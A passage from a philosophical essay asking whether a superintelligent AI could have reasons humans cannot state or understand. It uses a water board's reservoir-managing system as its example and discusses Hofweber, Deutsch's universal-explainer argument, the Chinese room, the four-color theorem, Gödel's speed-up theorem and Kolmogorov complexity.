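That seems a little unfair to Nagel. The nine-year-olds could repeat Davidson's argument word for word, and if it worked, they could rightly conclude that no truth lay beyond their language. If that conclusion would be false, the argument is flawed, even if Nagel has not found the faulty step. Davidson's best defense is that the conclusion would be true, because their language could express our mathematics even if none of them could follow it.

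Edward gives an example that supports this defense. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate on the board. The child doesn't understand, and tests show that the child will never understand such explanations except in easy positions. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as king and move. Similarly, superior beings might know truths that someone could translate into English but no English speaker could understand. Davidson could accept this without giving up his claims about translation.

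The child's difficulty seems practical, however. If the losing player has thirty legal replies at each turn, three turns give 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play to check. A child with a notebook and years to spare could check them one at a time. Edward's example shows that having all the right concepts is not enough for understanding, but it does not show that there is any truth a person with unlimited time and memory could not understand.

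Brierley also raises a more down-to-earth objection to Nagel in *The View from Nowhere*, a talk named after Nagel's book. The talk argues that people get their concepts from things that affect them physically, directly or through instruments, so we could form no specific idea of something that never affected us. Brierley doubts that we could even mean much by saying that such a thing exists. Even if this is right, it does not apply to the reservoir, because the water system's reason has to make a difference to something people can detect. Otherwise, draining the reservoir would not help the towns.

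### Games, theorems and other successes

Davidson was thinking of speakers, whose talk is the main evidence of what they think. A machine's success can be another kind of evidence. Nobody has to translate anything to see that a program has beaten the world's best chess players. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, and the board can measure how much water the towns have in September. Such success seems to show that there is reasoning inside the machine, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

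The machine's success probably shows only that some process in it responds to the features of the problem that matter. Natural selection produced the eye without thinking about optics. Davidson could therefore agree that the machine wins but deny that its uninterpreted states are thoughts. His denial would be less convincing if the successes were very varied. A system that handles floods, droughts and broken pumps in new combinations must be recombining what it has learned, which is a large part of having concepts. But it would still be unclear whether people lack those concepts.

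Chess and mathematics are poor places to look for facts that no human language could state. If a chess move wins by force, a tree of moves and replies completely explains why it wins. The tree may be far too large for anyone to read, but every branch is in human terms. Likewise, people can verify a machine's proof only if it is written in a formal language whose rules they can state. The machine may have found the move or the proof in a very strange way, but in these fields, where success is easiest to verify, people can be sure that a justification in human terms exists.

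Nobody wrote the rules of a river basin, so the board has no such assurance. If the system managed the water better than any engineer for decades, and engineers who studied everything it could tell them still did worse, the board could reasonably suspect that the explanations left something out. The missing part might be beyond human concepts, or it might be expressible in ordinary concepts but extremely long, and the system's record of success would be the same either way.

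### The incommunicability test

Hofweber first distinguishes inexpressible facts from several things that resemble them. The distances between all the grains of sand are inexpressible only in practice. People who say that words cannot express how happy they are can express it with "extremely happy", though those words don't make the hearer feel the same. Nobody will ever know whether the number of *T. rex* that ever lived was odd or even, but anybody can state both possibilities. Hofweber also doesn't count representations like photographs as statements, since a person could photograph something without being able to say what it was. By that standard, a complete recording of the water system's activations would not count as a statement of its reason.

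He proposes the incommunicability test to pick out facts that are inexpressible in principle. The test involves an imaginary alien who grasps a certain fact and has also mastered our language. If the alien could not convey the fact to us, whatever help it gave, the fact is beyond us in principle. The water system is in much the same position as this alien, since it produces fluent English, including the claim that it knows something it cannot convey. But one failed explanation in April would not show that the fact is beyond us, because the test covers every possible attempt.

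Hofweber thinks that lacking access to an object, such as a galaxy too far away for its light ever to reach us, would never be the real obstacle to stating a fact about it. The alien could tell us its name for the galaxy and we could start using it, as we use the name "Socrates" without having met him. Similarly, the alien could give us a word for a property, which might let us state the fact even if we did not understand what we were stating.

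Hofweber allows us to borrow the alien's names for ordinary objects but not names for whole facts. Otherwise, we could call a fact "Fred", say that Fred is true, and claim to have stated the fact. No fact would then be inexpressible.

Hofweber thinks the serious obstacle would be a missing structure. Simple sentences attribute a property to a thing, as in "the dam is old", while "the dam is safe because the gates are open" joins two sentences with "because". A mind with no equivalent of "because" could have a name for every dam and gate and still be unable to state that one fact explains another. Human languages do have "because", but Hofweber asks why we should expect them to have every such device needed to describe reality. Borrowing a name would not help, since a name cannot combine sentences. If the system's reason were inexpressible in this sense, it would involve things we could name,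 with our own words or borrowed ones, combined in a way that no human sentence could reproduce, rather than some unknown substance in the river.

### Four arguments for inexpressible facts

Hofweber gives four arguments that such facts exist. One of them, the argument from built-in limits, is close to Chomsky's. It holds that our minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, so we should not expect them to suit everything else. Vlerick's objection to Chomsky applies here too. People have also stated many facts about electrons, which are neither stable nor medium-sized in the way that apples are.

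The argument from analogy again compares us with animals. Hofweber's example is a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Aliens might find us similarly limited. Hofweber recognizes that a bee may not represent facts the way a sentence does, and may only carry information, as a thermometer does about temperature. He thinks this makes little difference, but it seems to weaken the comparison. If we have a language and the bee has nothing like one, then we and the bee are not two points on a single scale that must continue above us. Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better comparison because they do have a language, but it is less clear that they lack anything except concentration and memory.

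The argument from cardinality compares the number of facts with the number of sentences. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite stock, so all possible sentences can be put in a numbered list, the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. No such list can include all the real numbers, which are the numbers with endless decimal expansions. Given any list of real numbers, one can construct another that differs from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second place, and so on, so that it appears nowhere on the list. For each real number there is a separate fact, namely that it is a real number. There are therefore more facts than sentences, and we can have no sentence for most facts.

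The mathematics is correct, but the result matters little under the incommunicability test, because all the missing facts have the same form, "___ is a real number". We can state that form and lack only names to put in the blank, and an alien could supply any name we asked for. Hofweber himself concludes that counting arguments of this kind fail once we allow borrowed names for objects. Such arguments give the board no reason to think that any particular fact about the reservoir is inexpressible.

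The last argument is that what is true and what people can state are different things, so if people could state every fact, we would want to know why. Idealists could answer that reality depends on our minds, but Hofweber rejects this explanation because there were electrons before there were people. Without a better explanation, we should expect there to be facts we cannot state.

This argument is probably the best of the four, since it needs no comparison with bees and no assumption about evolution. Its weakness is that someone may find an explanation. For example, a language whose speakers can keep adding and combining words might be able to state whatever any other language can, much as one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers would, if true, provide roughly this kind of explanation.

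### Hofweber's case for the opposite view

Hofweber has his own explanation, drawn from the study of language, which leads him to reject all four arguments. If a girl wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something, although there are no unicorns. So "something" here cannot mean that there exists a thing which she wants. Hofweber argues that words like "something" and "everything" can be used either to talk about the things that exist or to sum up sentences of the speaker's own language. In the second use, "she wants something" amounts to "she wants a unicorn, or she wants a pony, or she wants a sandwich", and so on through every phrase that could follow "she wants".

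He thinks talk about facts works in the second way, a view he calls internalism. "Every fact can be stated" is then shorthand for an endless list: we can state that grass is green, we can state that snow is white, and so on for every sentence in our language. Each item on the list is plainly true, so every fact can be stated. To cover the real numbers, he lets the sentences contain words like "it" and "that", which can stand for any object.

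If this is right, no alien or machine could state a fact that we could not, because no such facts exist. Hofweber calls this view conceptual idealism in *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism*. On this view, the truth of facts does not depend on people, and there would have been dinosaurs even if no one had ever talked about them. Only the range of possible facts depends on us, in the sense that it cannot extend beyond what we can in principle state.

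Hofweber admits that this may look like a trick. He considers someone who claims to own everything because "everything" refers only to their own belongings. He replies that this person has restricted the word, whereas internalism is a claim about how everyone's unrestricted talk about facts already works. Philosophers of language disagree about whether that claim is correct, which is largely an empirical question about language.

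The argument may prove too much. Someone in 1750 could have used it to show that the English of the time could state every fact, even though nobody yet had the concept of entropy. Hofweber might reply that people could already have stated facts about entropy by pointing to suitable objects, for instance by saying that this flask has more of whatever that process increases. But this is stating a fact only in a very loose sense, and the speaker would have understood very little of it.

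The view would also do little to reassure the water board. Hofweber allows that aliens could surpass us in many ways, and even that they might have something that resembles content but is not content. A machine could have internal states that matched no human sentence and still guided its decisions extremely well. If conceptual idealism is true, we would be wrong to say that these states represent facts we cannot state. The board would have to describe them differently, and it would still not know why the system called for an empty reservoir.

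### The sub-algebra hypothesis

If internalism is false and there are inexpressible facts, it is surprising that we never seem to come across one. Hofweber's post *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, on the Blog of the APA, imagines a squirrel living on the window sill of the unemployment office in Athens, surrounded by facts about the Greek economy that it cannot represent. If we are like the squirrel, why does nobody ever open a door and see something that none of their concepts fit? A creature that could represent only things whose English names begin with *b* would notice such failures all the time.

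Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, answers with an analogy from arithmetic in which the whole numbers, positive and negative, can think. They can refer to one another, and they have the concepts of addition, subtraction and multiplication. They can ask what 7 − 4 is, or 8 × 3, and the answer is always another whole number. Mathematicians say that the whole numbers are closed under these operations. There are infinitely many fractions between any two whole numbers, but no sum, difference or product of whole numbers is a fraction, so it would seem obvious to the whole numbers that nothing else exists.

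A small addition to their concepts would change this. If they learned of the number 1/2, they could multiply it by itself to get 1/4, multiply by 1/2 again to get 1/8, add those to get 3/8, and reach every fraction whose denominator is a power of two. They would still never reach 1/3, but if they learned to divide, they could reach all the fractions.

In algebra, a part of a structure that is closed in this way is called a sub-algebra. The sub-algebra hypothesis is that the facts people can state form a closed part of a larger reality, and that finding causes and explanations never leads out of it. Under this hypothesis, if we can state that something happened, we can also state what caused it, and if we can state a fact, we can state what explains it, even if we never discover that the explanation is right. Inexpressible facts could then be all around us without ever being the answer to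 an ordinary question. They would matter only for questions about reality as a whole. People might wrongly conclude that everything is physical, just as someone who knew only whole numbers would wrongly conclude that every number is whole.

Why the reservoir should be drained is an ordinary, local question. The board can state that draining it in April will leave the towns with more water in September, so if the hypothesis is true, people can also state the explanation. The system's reply, read in its strongest sense, would then be wrong. The explanation might still be enormously long, since Hofweber's claim is only about what people could state with unlimited time and memory.

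McGinn would deny that our concepts are closed under explanation. We can all state that people are conscious, but he holds that we cannot conceive of the brain property, P, that explains this. The concepts of his Humean mind aren't closed under explanation either, because it can describe what happens in the warm flask but cannot state the explanation. So he and Hofweber cannot both be right about human beings, unless P is a property we can represent but not understand. Hofweber says it is unclear whether McGinn means that we cannot represent P or only that we cannot understand it. If a borrowed name is enough to state a fact, we can already state that P explains consciousness, and the conflict is about understanding.

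There is little evidence for closure. Hofweber points out that when we ask for a cause or an explanation, we can generally state the answer, even if we don't know that it is the right one. But we can confirm this only for questions that somebody has answered, and those are bound to have answers we can state. An unanswered question whose answer lay beyond our concepts would look just like one that needed more research. The Humean mind, looking at the flask, would see an ordinary flask and a problem that nobody had solved yet. Hofweber also argues that a closed system of concepts would be stable, whereas one with gaps would tend to develop further. That may be so, but human concepts are still developing quickly, which might mean that they are not yet closed.

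It also matters whether closure would give us every explanation of a fact or only some explanation. Engineers can record every number that the water system computed before it gave its order, so in one sense they can already state what caused the order. A second explanation might describe the rock and water, and a third might use a concept only the system had to show in a few steps why this basin behaves as it does. If people could state the first two but not the third, the hypothesis could still be true, and the system would still have a reason that people couldn't state.

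### Borrowing an alien's words

In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund discusses whether people could express a reason from a language unlike any human one simply by borrowing its words. He calls a language alien if its structure differs from that of familiar languages, either in the kinds of expression it contains or in how it combines them. English has names, which stand for objects, and predicates, which attribute properties to them. An alien language might have neither. Eklund thinks that reality may have features that only such a language could "present". English speakers could still describe these features, for example as whatever the aliens are talking about.

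Eklund illustrates the difference by letting the letter A mean the same as the sentence "Socrates is wise". Both are true in the same circumstances, but only the sentence shows that there is a person who has a quality. Suppose that angels use the word "flurg" for something no human language can present, and we introduce the word F for whatever they mean by it. Eklund accepts that F may refer to the same thing as "flurg", but denies that it represents that thing in the way the angels' word does.

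Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that this is not a limit of our language. Even the letter A can display the structure of "Socrates is wise" if we agree that its crossbar stands for Socrates, the upside-down V for being wise, and the join between them for Socrates having that quality. The letter and the sentence then match part for part. Mathematicians call such a match a homomorphism, a mapping in which combining two parts and then translating the result gives the same thing as translating the parts and then combining them. Richardson suggests that we could likewise stipulate that F has whatever structure makes the angels' word a good representation. This might be impossible in practice, but he sees no reason it would be impossible in principle.

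The example "Socrates is wise" makes the stipulation look more useful than it is, because we already know both structures and can set up the match. With "flurg" we could only declare that a match exists, and Richardson concedes that he could not construct it. The declaration would give us a label for the fact but bring us no closer to reasoning with it.

Richardson agrees that the borrower would be missing something, and argues that what they would lack is a kind of understanding. Some philosophers think that understanding an utterance means knowing what it means. People could have this indirect understanding of an alien language, since they could know that "flurg" refers to whatever the angels use it for. Others think that understanding an utterance means having the thought it expresses when one hears it. This direct understanding requires a mind that can have the thought. Richardson therefore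 proposes to call a language alien if understanding it directly takes mental resources that familiar languages do not require.

Humans might be able to learn a language that is alien in this sense. Richardson imagines one that only a hearer who forms mental images could directly understand. This language would be alien if our own languages do not require imagery, but people who can picture things might still learn it. Other alien languages might need abilities that no human has. Richardson also accepts that some facts could be inexpressible in Hofweber's sense. A speaker can introduce a new word into a public language by stipulation, but it is doubtful that anyone can acquire a new kind of thought that way.

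If the water system told the board to drain the reservoir because the river was in state K, which no human could conceive, the board members could record that reason and report it accurately to the towns downstream. But they could not work out for themselves why K calls for an empty reservoir, or whether it would also matter in the next valley. They could state the reason, as the sub-algebra hypothesis predicts, without understanding it.

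## The claim that people can understand any explanation

David Deutsch would deny that any state of the river could be like K. If K really explains why the reservoir should be empty, he thinks people can come to understand it. This is what he means by calling people universal explainers, and his argument begins with computers.

### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, starts from this reply. Rees might mean that our brains are too slow or have too little memory. Deutsch answers that computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Rees might instead mean that some other intelligence could understand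 things that we couldn't understand even with such aids. Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, and he compares it to believing in the supernatural. He says that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the Greek myths.

He filled in more of the reasoning when he spoke to Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) and to Patel. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

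1. Explanations are a kind of information, and physical objects can process information in only one basic way, which is computation.
2. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. So a superintelligence could have better hardware than a brain only by having more speed or memory, and people can use the same technology to add both to themselves.
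5. All other differences between minds lie in their software, which includes their knowledge, and people can acquire new knowledge.
6. The ability to understand explanations is general. A mind that has it can in time apply it to anything that has an explanation, and people have it.
7. So people can come to understand any explanation.

### What a universal computer is

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one symbol at a time, by following a finite table of rules. For example, the machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the right-hand digit and following two rules. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves one place to the left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

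Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. This universal machine has another machine's table of rules written in code on its tape, and it looks up each rule and carries it out. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch explains that an ordinary computer differs from this ideal only in that it has limited memory and eventually breaks down.

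A person with pencil and paper can do the same job, since looking up a rule and changing a symbol takes no special talent. The novelist Greg Egan uses this idea in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), where he says that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar, and that with patience "and a very large notebook" people could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to tell them.

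The board could therefore run the water system's program by hand. If the system is a neural network with 100 billion connections, using it once takes about 200 billion multiplications and additions. A clerk who did one every ten seconds without stopping would finish in about 63,000 years. This is impractical, but Deutsch's claim is about what is possible in principle.

A universal computer cannot answer every question. Turing proved, for instance, that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. But the water system is also a program, so it is subject to this limit too and gains no advantage over the board. Deutsch told Patel that even if a law of physics contained a function nobody could compute, people could still understand the function's properties, though they could make fewer predictions.

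In an essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch says that the laws of physics allow a computer to emulate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as anyone likes. If so, a computer could do whatever a brain does. Conversely, a person with pencil and paper can carry out whatever a computer does. Neither point shows that the person would understand what the computer was doing.

### Running a program without understanding it

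Someone could follow the rules for adding one to a number without knowing that the marks stood for numbers. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle based a thought experiment, the Chinese room, on this kind of case. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes, and passes back sensible answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the room as a whole, including the person, the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese.

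The board doesn't need to settle that dispute, because both sides agree that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese. A clerk who finished the calculation after 63,000 years and arrived at the order to drain the reservoir would understand the reason for it no better than before.

One contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives a more everyday example. In kindergarten, the contributor could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, and so to carry out any step in a logical computation, but would not have known what the steps were for or how they related to anything else. After forgetting a rule, the contributor could not have worked it out again and might not have noticed it was missing.

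These examples are a serious problem for Egan's version of the argument, but Deutsch doesn't say that carrying out a program's steps is the same as understanding. He thinks understanding is itself something a program does, and that a brain could run that program. The clerk runs the water system's program on paper, alongside the clerk's own thoughts, but would have to learn to think the reason through to understand it.

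In Walker's conversation, Deutsch says, "I am a computer program." If a person is a program, we can infer little about what the person could understand from what the brain could run. A laptop can run any program, but that doesn't mean its chess program could fill in a tax return. Similarly, a human brain might be able to run a mind that understood K even if the mind it is running now never could.

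Deutsch told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn a language. He thinks very delicate surgery could in principle give a chimpanzee ideas that would make it effectively a person. On this view, chimpanzees have good enough hardware to understand quantum theory, but they can't understand it as they are because they lack the right program. People may also lack a program they would need to understand some explanations.

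### Whether explaining is all or nothing

Deutsch answers that no further program of that kind exists, because the ability to explain doesn't come in an endless series of levels. He calls the change from limited abilities to general ones a "jump to universality". One of his examples is written numbers. In tally marks or Roman numerals, large enough numbers require either impractically many marks or new symbols. With ten digits and a rule about their places, people can write any whole number. He thinks people made a similar jump in their ability to explain things.

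The example also shows that a system can be universal in one domain but not in every domain. The ten digits can express every whole number, but people needed something more, such as a fraction bar, to write one third exactly. Someone who used only the digits might not suspect that anything was missing, just like Hofweber's thinking whole numbers. Human explanation could likewise be open-ended and still leave something out.

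Deutsch is more cautious about this step in his book than in some of his interviews. He writes that general-purpose explaining, consciousness and related attributes seem to have arrived in humans together. He tentatively assumes that they belong to the same level because he knows of no plausible argument that they don't. But he told Harris that his view about human understanding was a conclusion rather than a thesis.

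In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar conjecture that people could understand everything important to the behavior of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices. A weaker version covers most of the important behavior. They model the idea on the theory of universal computers, but leave it to others to define the class and to prove or refute the conjecture. They note that the conjecture would be false if machines relied heavily on concepts that nobody could translate into human terms.

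Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural might support the conjecture even without a proof. He told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible needs to explain why, because otherwise people could defend any claim the same way. For example, someone could suggest that a robot reciting prepared lines had replaced Patel a minute ago, and no experiment could refute this in time.

That is a reasonable reply to someone who only says there might be things we can't understand. It is less convincing against McGinn, who gave an explanation of why human concepts would fall short and insisted that the missing property of the brain was natural. His explanation has weak steps, but it is not an appeal to magic. The water system also has a record that the board can check. If it kept managing the river better than any engineer, and nobody could find out how, it would be odd to compare its reason to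 a Greek myth, since the river could still be explained, though perhaps not to us.

### Memory, time and attention

Unlike Turing's machine, which has an endless tape, a person has limited memory and a limited lifespan. Some contributors to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object that limited memory therefore limits which theories a person can entertain. Deutsch accepts that no computer will ever have enough memory and time to simulate the whole universe. He told Patel that the idea of a universal computer makes sense only when we separate such limits from limits on what kinds of computation are possible.

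In a conversation with Sam Harris, David Deutsch imagined an alien whose knowledge would take up a terabyte, while a human brain can hold perhaps a tenth of that. He said people could enlarge their brains in that case, since no law of nature forbids it.

More storage might not be enough. A reader commenting on *Interview with Greg Egan* points out that grasping a complicated relationship seems to require holding several of its parts in mind at once. Someone who read the water system's reason from an enormous notebook would still have to take it in a few lines at a time. People often get around this by learning to treat a group of ideas as one, but nobody has shown that this works for every explanation. If it doesn't, the board members would need brains that could hold more at once, and Deutsch's implants would be necessary rather than convenient.

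### Creating an explanation and learning one

Patel asked Deutsch whether a village idiot could create the theory of quantum computing. The board has an easier task, because its members only have to understand a reason the water system already has.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) grants that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than creating it, but argues that both could take more than any human has. It suggests that people could not understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This threshold is hard to interpret because IQ scores compare people with one another. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average on the usual scale, and with no actual person at that level, we can't infer from the score what such a person could understand that others could not.

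In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), TNO asked Deutsch whether AI could give explanations at a level humans can understand, and he said yes. But in his theory of knowledge, learning resembles creating. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge begins as guesses the mind makes to solve a problem. A pupil therefore has to guess what the teacher means, find the mistakes and guess again.

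In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch adds that nobody can program people to follow arbitrary instructions indefinitely, because they may not want to, which makes them less like universal computers that run whatever program they receive. The water system could not load its reason into the board members' minds. They would have to recreate it themselves, and Deutsch's argument about hardware doesn't show that they would succeed.

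### Why some people understand more than others

People differ greatly in what they can learn, which seems surprising if they are universal explainers. Patel pointed out that between a fifth and a quarter of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driver's license. It isn't obvious that these adults could come to understand quantum computing.

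Deutsch said that people can understand any explanation, apart from those with serious brain defects. If a quarter of the population cannot do something, he argued, the problem must be in their software. His example was his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to go through learning it. When Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. People who can't read a license might likewise need to learn much of an unfamiliar culture before quantum computing made sense to them.

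The argument from numbers is weak. Short-sightedness affects at least as many people, and it has a physical cause, the shape of the eye. The Mandarin example is better because it shows that people may fail to learn something well within their abilities. But if Deutsch can attribute every failure to too little motivation, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against him.

Patel then turned to identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that genes matter a great deal. Deutsch replied that the real cause might be something nobody had thought to measure, such as how adults treat a child of about four, which could depend on a trait that twins share. He also said that software can be genetic and still be changeable.

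In Walker's conversation, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that heritability is well above zero for nearly every measurable psychological trait. He agreed that this statistic describes differences within a group and doesn't explain how any one person came to think something. It also describes people as they live now. Twin studies don't follow people who have had unlimited time and excellent teaching, so they can't show whether such people would reach a limit on what they can understand.

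History gives Deutsch some support. Harris asked him to imagine a world of seven billion people who could not begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch replied that something like this was true for almost all of human existence, because people had the capacity but the wrong culture. If their brains were much like ours, the fact that they didn't do science isn't evidence that they couldn't have learned it. So people can have abilities they never use, but those abilities may still have limits.

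### Whether an augmented person still counts as us

The claim that people can understand any explanation has two readings. The strong reading is that people could do so with the minds they have now, given enough time, paper and teaching. The weak reading is that they could do so after suitable changes to their brains, which might include new ways of forming concepts.

Deutsch often argues for the weak reading. He told Patel that Rees might imagine aliens whose brains have special hardware for certain concepts, but that such hardware could only be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. On his account, engineers could in principle build a device that sent the same signals. A person born without the part of the brain needed for love could then feel love, and someone who lacked the part needed for a mathematical insight could have the insight.

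The weak reading is plausible if minds are physical and engineering has no relevant limits, but it is compatible with cognitive closure. McGinn defined closure in terms of the ways a type of mind has of forming concepts, so a person who gained new ways of forming them would have a different type of mind. People as they are now could be closed to an explanation that their augmented descendants could understand. On this reading, chimpanzees would also count as able to understand quantum theory if surgery could turn them into people who understood it.

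It matters, then, whether the augmented person is still one of us. A notebook or a faster calculator barely changes how someone thinks, and an implant that holds more facts probably wouldn't either. Replacing the way a person forms concepts might be more like creating a new person who shares some of the old one's memories. Deutsch could reply that education gives children new concepts, and nobody thinks it turns them into different people. If someone chose each change and could follow how one led to the next, it would be reasonable to say that the same person had come to understand K. This would be much less clear if an operation rewrote half of the person's mind overnight.

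Deutsch's promise is weaker still because he counts any universal explainer as a person, including an AI. If the water system is a universal explainer, then a person already understands why the reservoir should be empty, even if nobody on the board does.

Suppose the board sends one of its engineers to have an implant, and she comes back saying that she understands the order and that it is right. If she can explain it to her colleagues, they did not need implants to understand it. Otherwise, they have a second expert whose reasoning they can't follow. They may trust her more than the machine because they have known her for years, but they will still be taking her word for it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes the same argument about a future self, who might come to understand anything but could not return to explain it to the present self.

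The other board members could get implants too, if they were willing, but the technology might not be ready in time. Harris worried that engineers might build a superintelligence before they knew how to connect brains to it. Deutsch thought this rather implausible, because slower machines would come first and people could use the same technology to keep up. Even if Deutsch is right, the order arrives in April, and the board members have to decide about it with the minds they have then.

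## Reasons that are too long to follow

A reason might be too long for the board to follow, even if every step in it is easy. Philosophers began to argue about such reasons after 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to prove a theorem about maps.

### The four-color theorem

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that regions with a common border get different colors. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) dates the problem to the 1850s. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by contradiction. If some maps needed five colors, there would be a smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of neighboring regions and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that if the smallest map contained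 it, the map could be shrunk and still need five colors. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colors.

Anybody can follow that outline. The computer's part took more than a thousand hours of machine time. *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, describes the proof as one that no human can check.

Thomas Tymoczko treated this as a philosophical problem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He thought mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable, and possible in principle to write out in a formal language. A proof is surveyable if a person can take it in and check it as a whole. Appel and Haken's proof was convincing, and someone could probably formalize it, but nobody could survey the computer's part. Mathematicians believed that part much as physicists believe a measurement,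 because they trusted the equipment. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of a proof.

Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon's early proofs are brilliant, and other Martians can check them. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check. By then his colleagues trust him, and they begin to write "Simon says" in their own proofs in place of an argument. He thought that citing a computer had the same logical form, though people have better evidence about how computers work than the Martians have about Simon. The water board is in the Martians' position, with eight good years as its evidence.

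Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. A professor can survey longer proofs than a student can, and it would be odd if whether an argument is a proof depended on which of them was reading it. This seems right about proofs, but it doesn't solve the board's problem, because the board needs to know what its own members can check.

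Tymoczko was right that someone could formalize the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-color theorem among those with a formal proof. A formal proof is one that someone has checked down to the basic rules of logic, nearly always with a computer. Formalization made the theorem more certain but no easier to survey. In the 1990s a team including Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* still described the result as "not yet fully understood".

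### How a new assumption can shorten a proof

The length of a proof depends on what the reader already accepts. Kurt Gödel published a result about this in 1936, now called the speed-up theorem. To illustrate it with an artificial example, let S be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "No proof of this sentence in S has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

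Suppose S contained a proof of G with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. S could then verify that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so S would prove both G and its negation. A consistent system can't do that, so no such proof exists, and G is true. S can prove G by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof of G. But since G is true, any proof of it in S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

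The argument in the last paragraph was short because it assumed that S is consistent, which S cannot prove. Adding that assumption to S gives a stronger system in which G has a short proof. According to Gödel's theorem, for any computable limit on how much longer proofs may become in the weaker system, such as the square of their length in the stronger one, the shortest proofs of infinitely many theorems exceed that limit. In 1987 George Boolos gave a less contrived example, an inference about a fast-growing function. Its proof takes about a page in a logic that can generalize about properties, but needs more symbols than the universe has room for in a logic that can generalize only about objects.

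So the water system's reason might take millions of pages if it starts from the hydrology that engineers know, and one page if it starts from a principle that the system has found. If people can state that principle, the reason was never beyond human concepts, but they would still need grounds to believe the principle. The board would have to accept it, perhaps after testing it against the records of past floods, before using the short explanation, just as anyone using the short proof of G must first accept that S is consistent.

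### Descriptions that nobody can shorten

Sometimes no new principle will shorten the reasoning. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

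Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no description much shorter than themselves, and this can be proved by counting. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits. A program more than ten digits shorter than the string it prints has at most 989 digits, and there are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs that short. Each prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 (2¹⁰) can be printed by such a program.

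Most possible strings have no short description, but this doesn't show that most of a superintelligence's reasons would have no short version, because nearly all of those strings are noise. A reason for draining a reservoir has to hold up in Aprils for which the system has no data. It can do that only if something about the river repeats, and whatever repeats makes a shorter description possible. Li (2026) similarly argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that people can predict how a gas will expand without tracking each particle, and that no creature could predict anything if every event depended on the exact position of every atom.

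A good reason can still contain a lot of detail that nobody can compress. If the dam has 40,000 small cracks in no particular pattern, an exact statement of its condition has to list them all. The board might be able to decide from a summary that omits almost all of this, such as "There are too many cracks near the base." That summary would not be enough if the wall were close to failure and the answer depended on how particular cracks lined up.

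The system would also find it hard to prove that its reason had no short version. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that every consistent formal system of a suitable kind has a complexity limit that it cannot prove any particular string exceeds. Failing to find a short description does not prove that there is none, because a more thorough search might find one.

### Chess endgame tables

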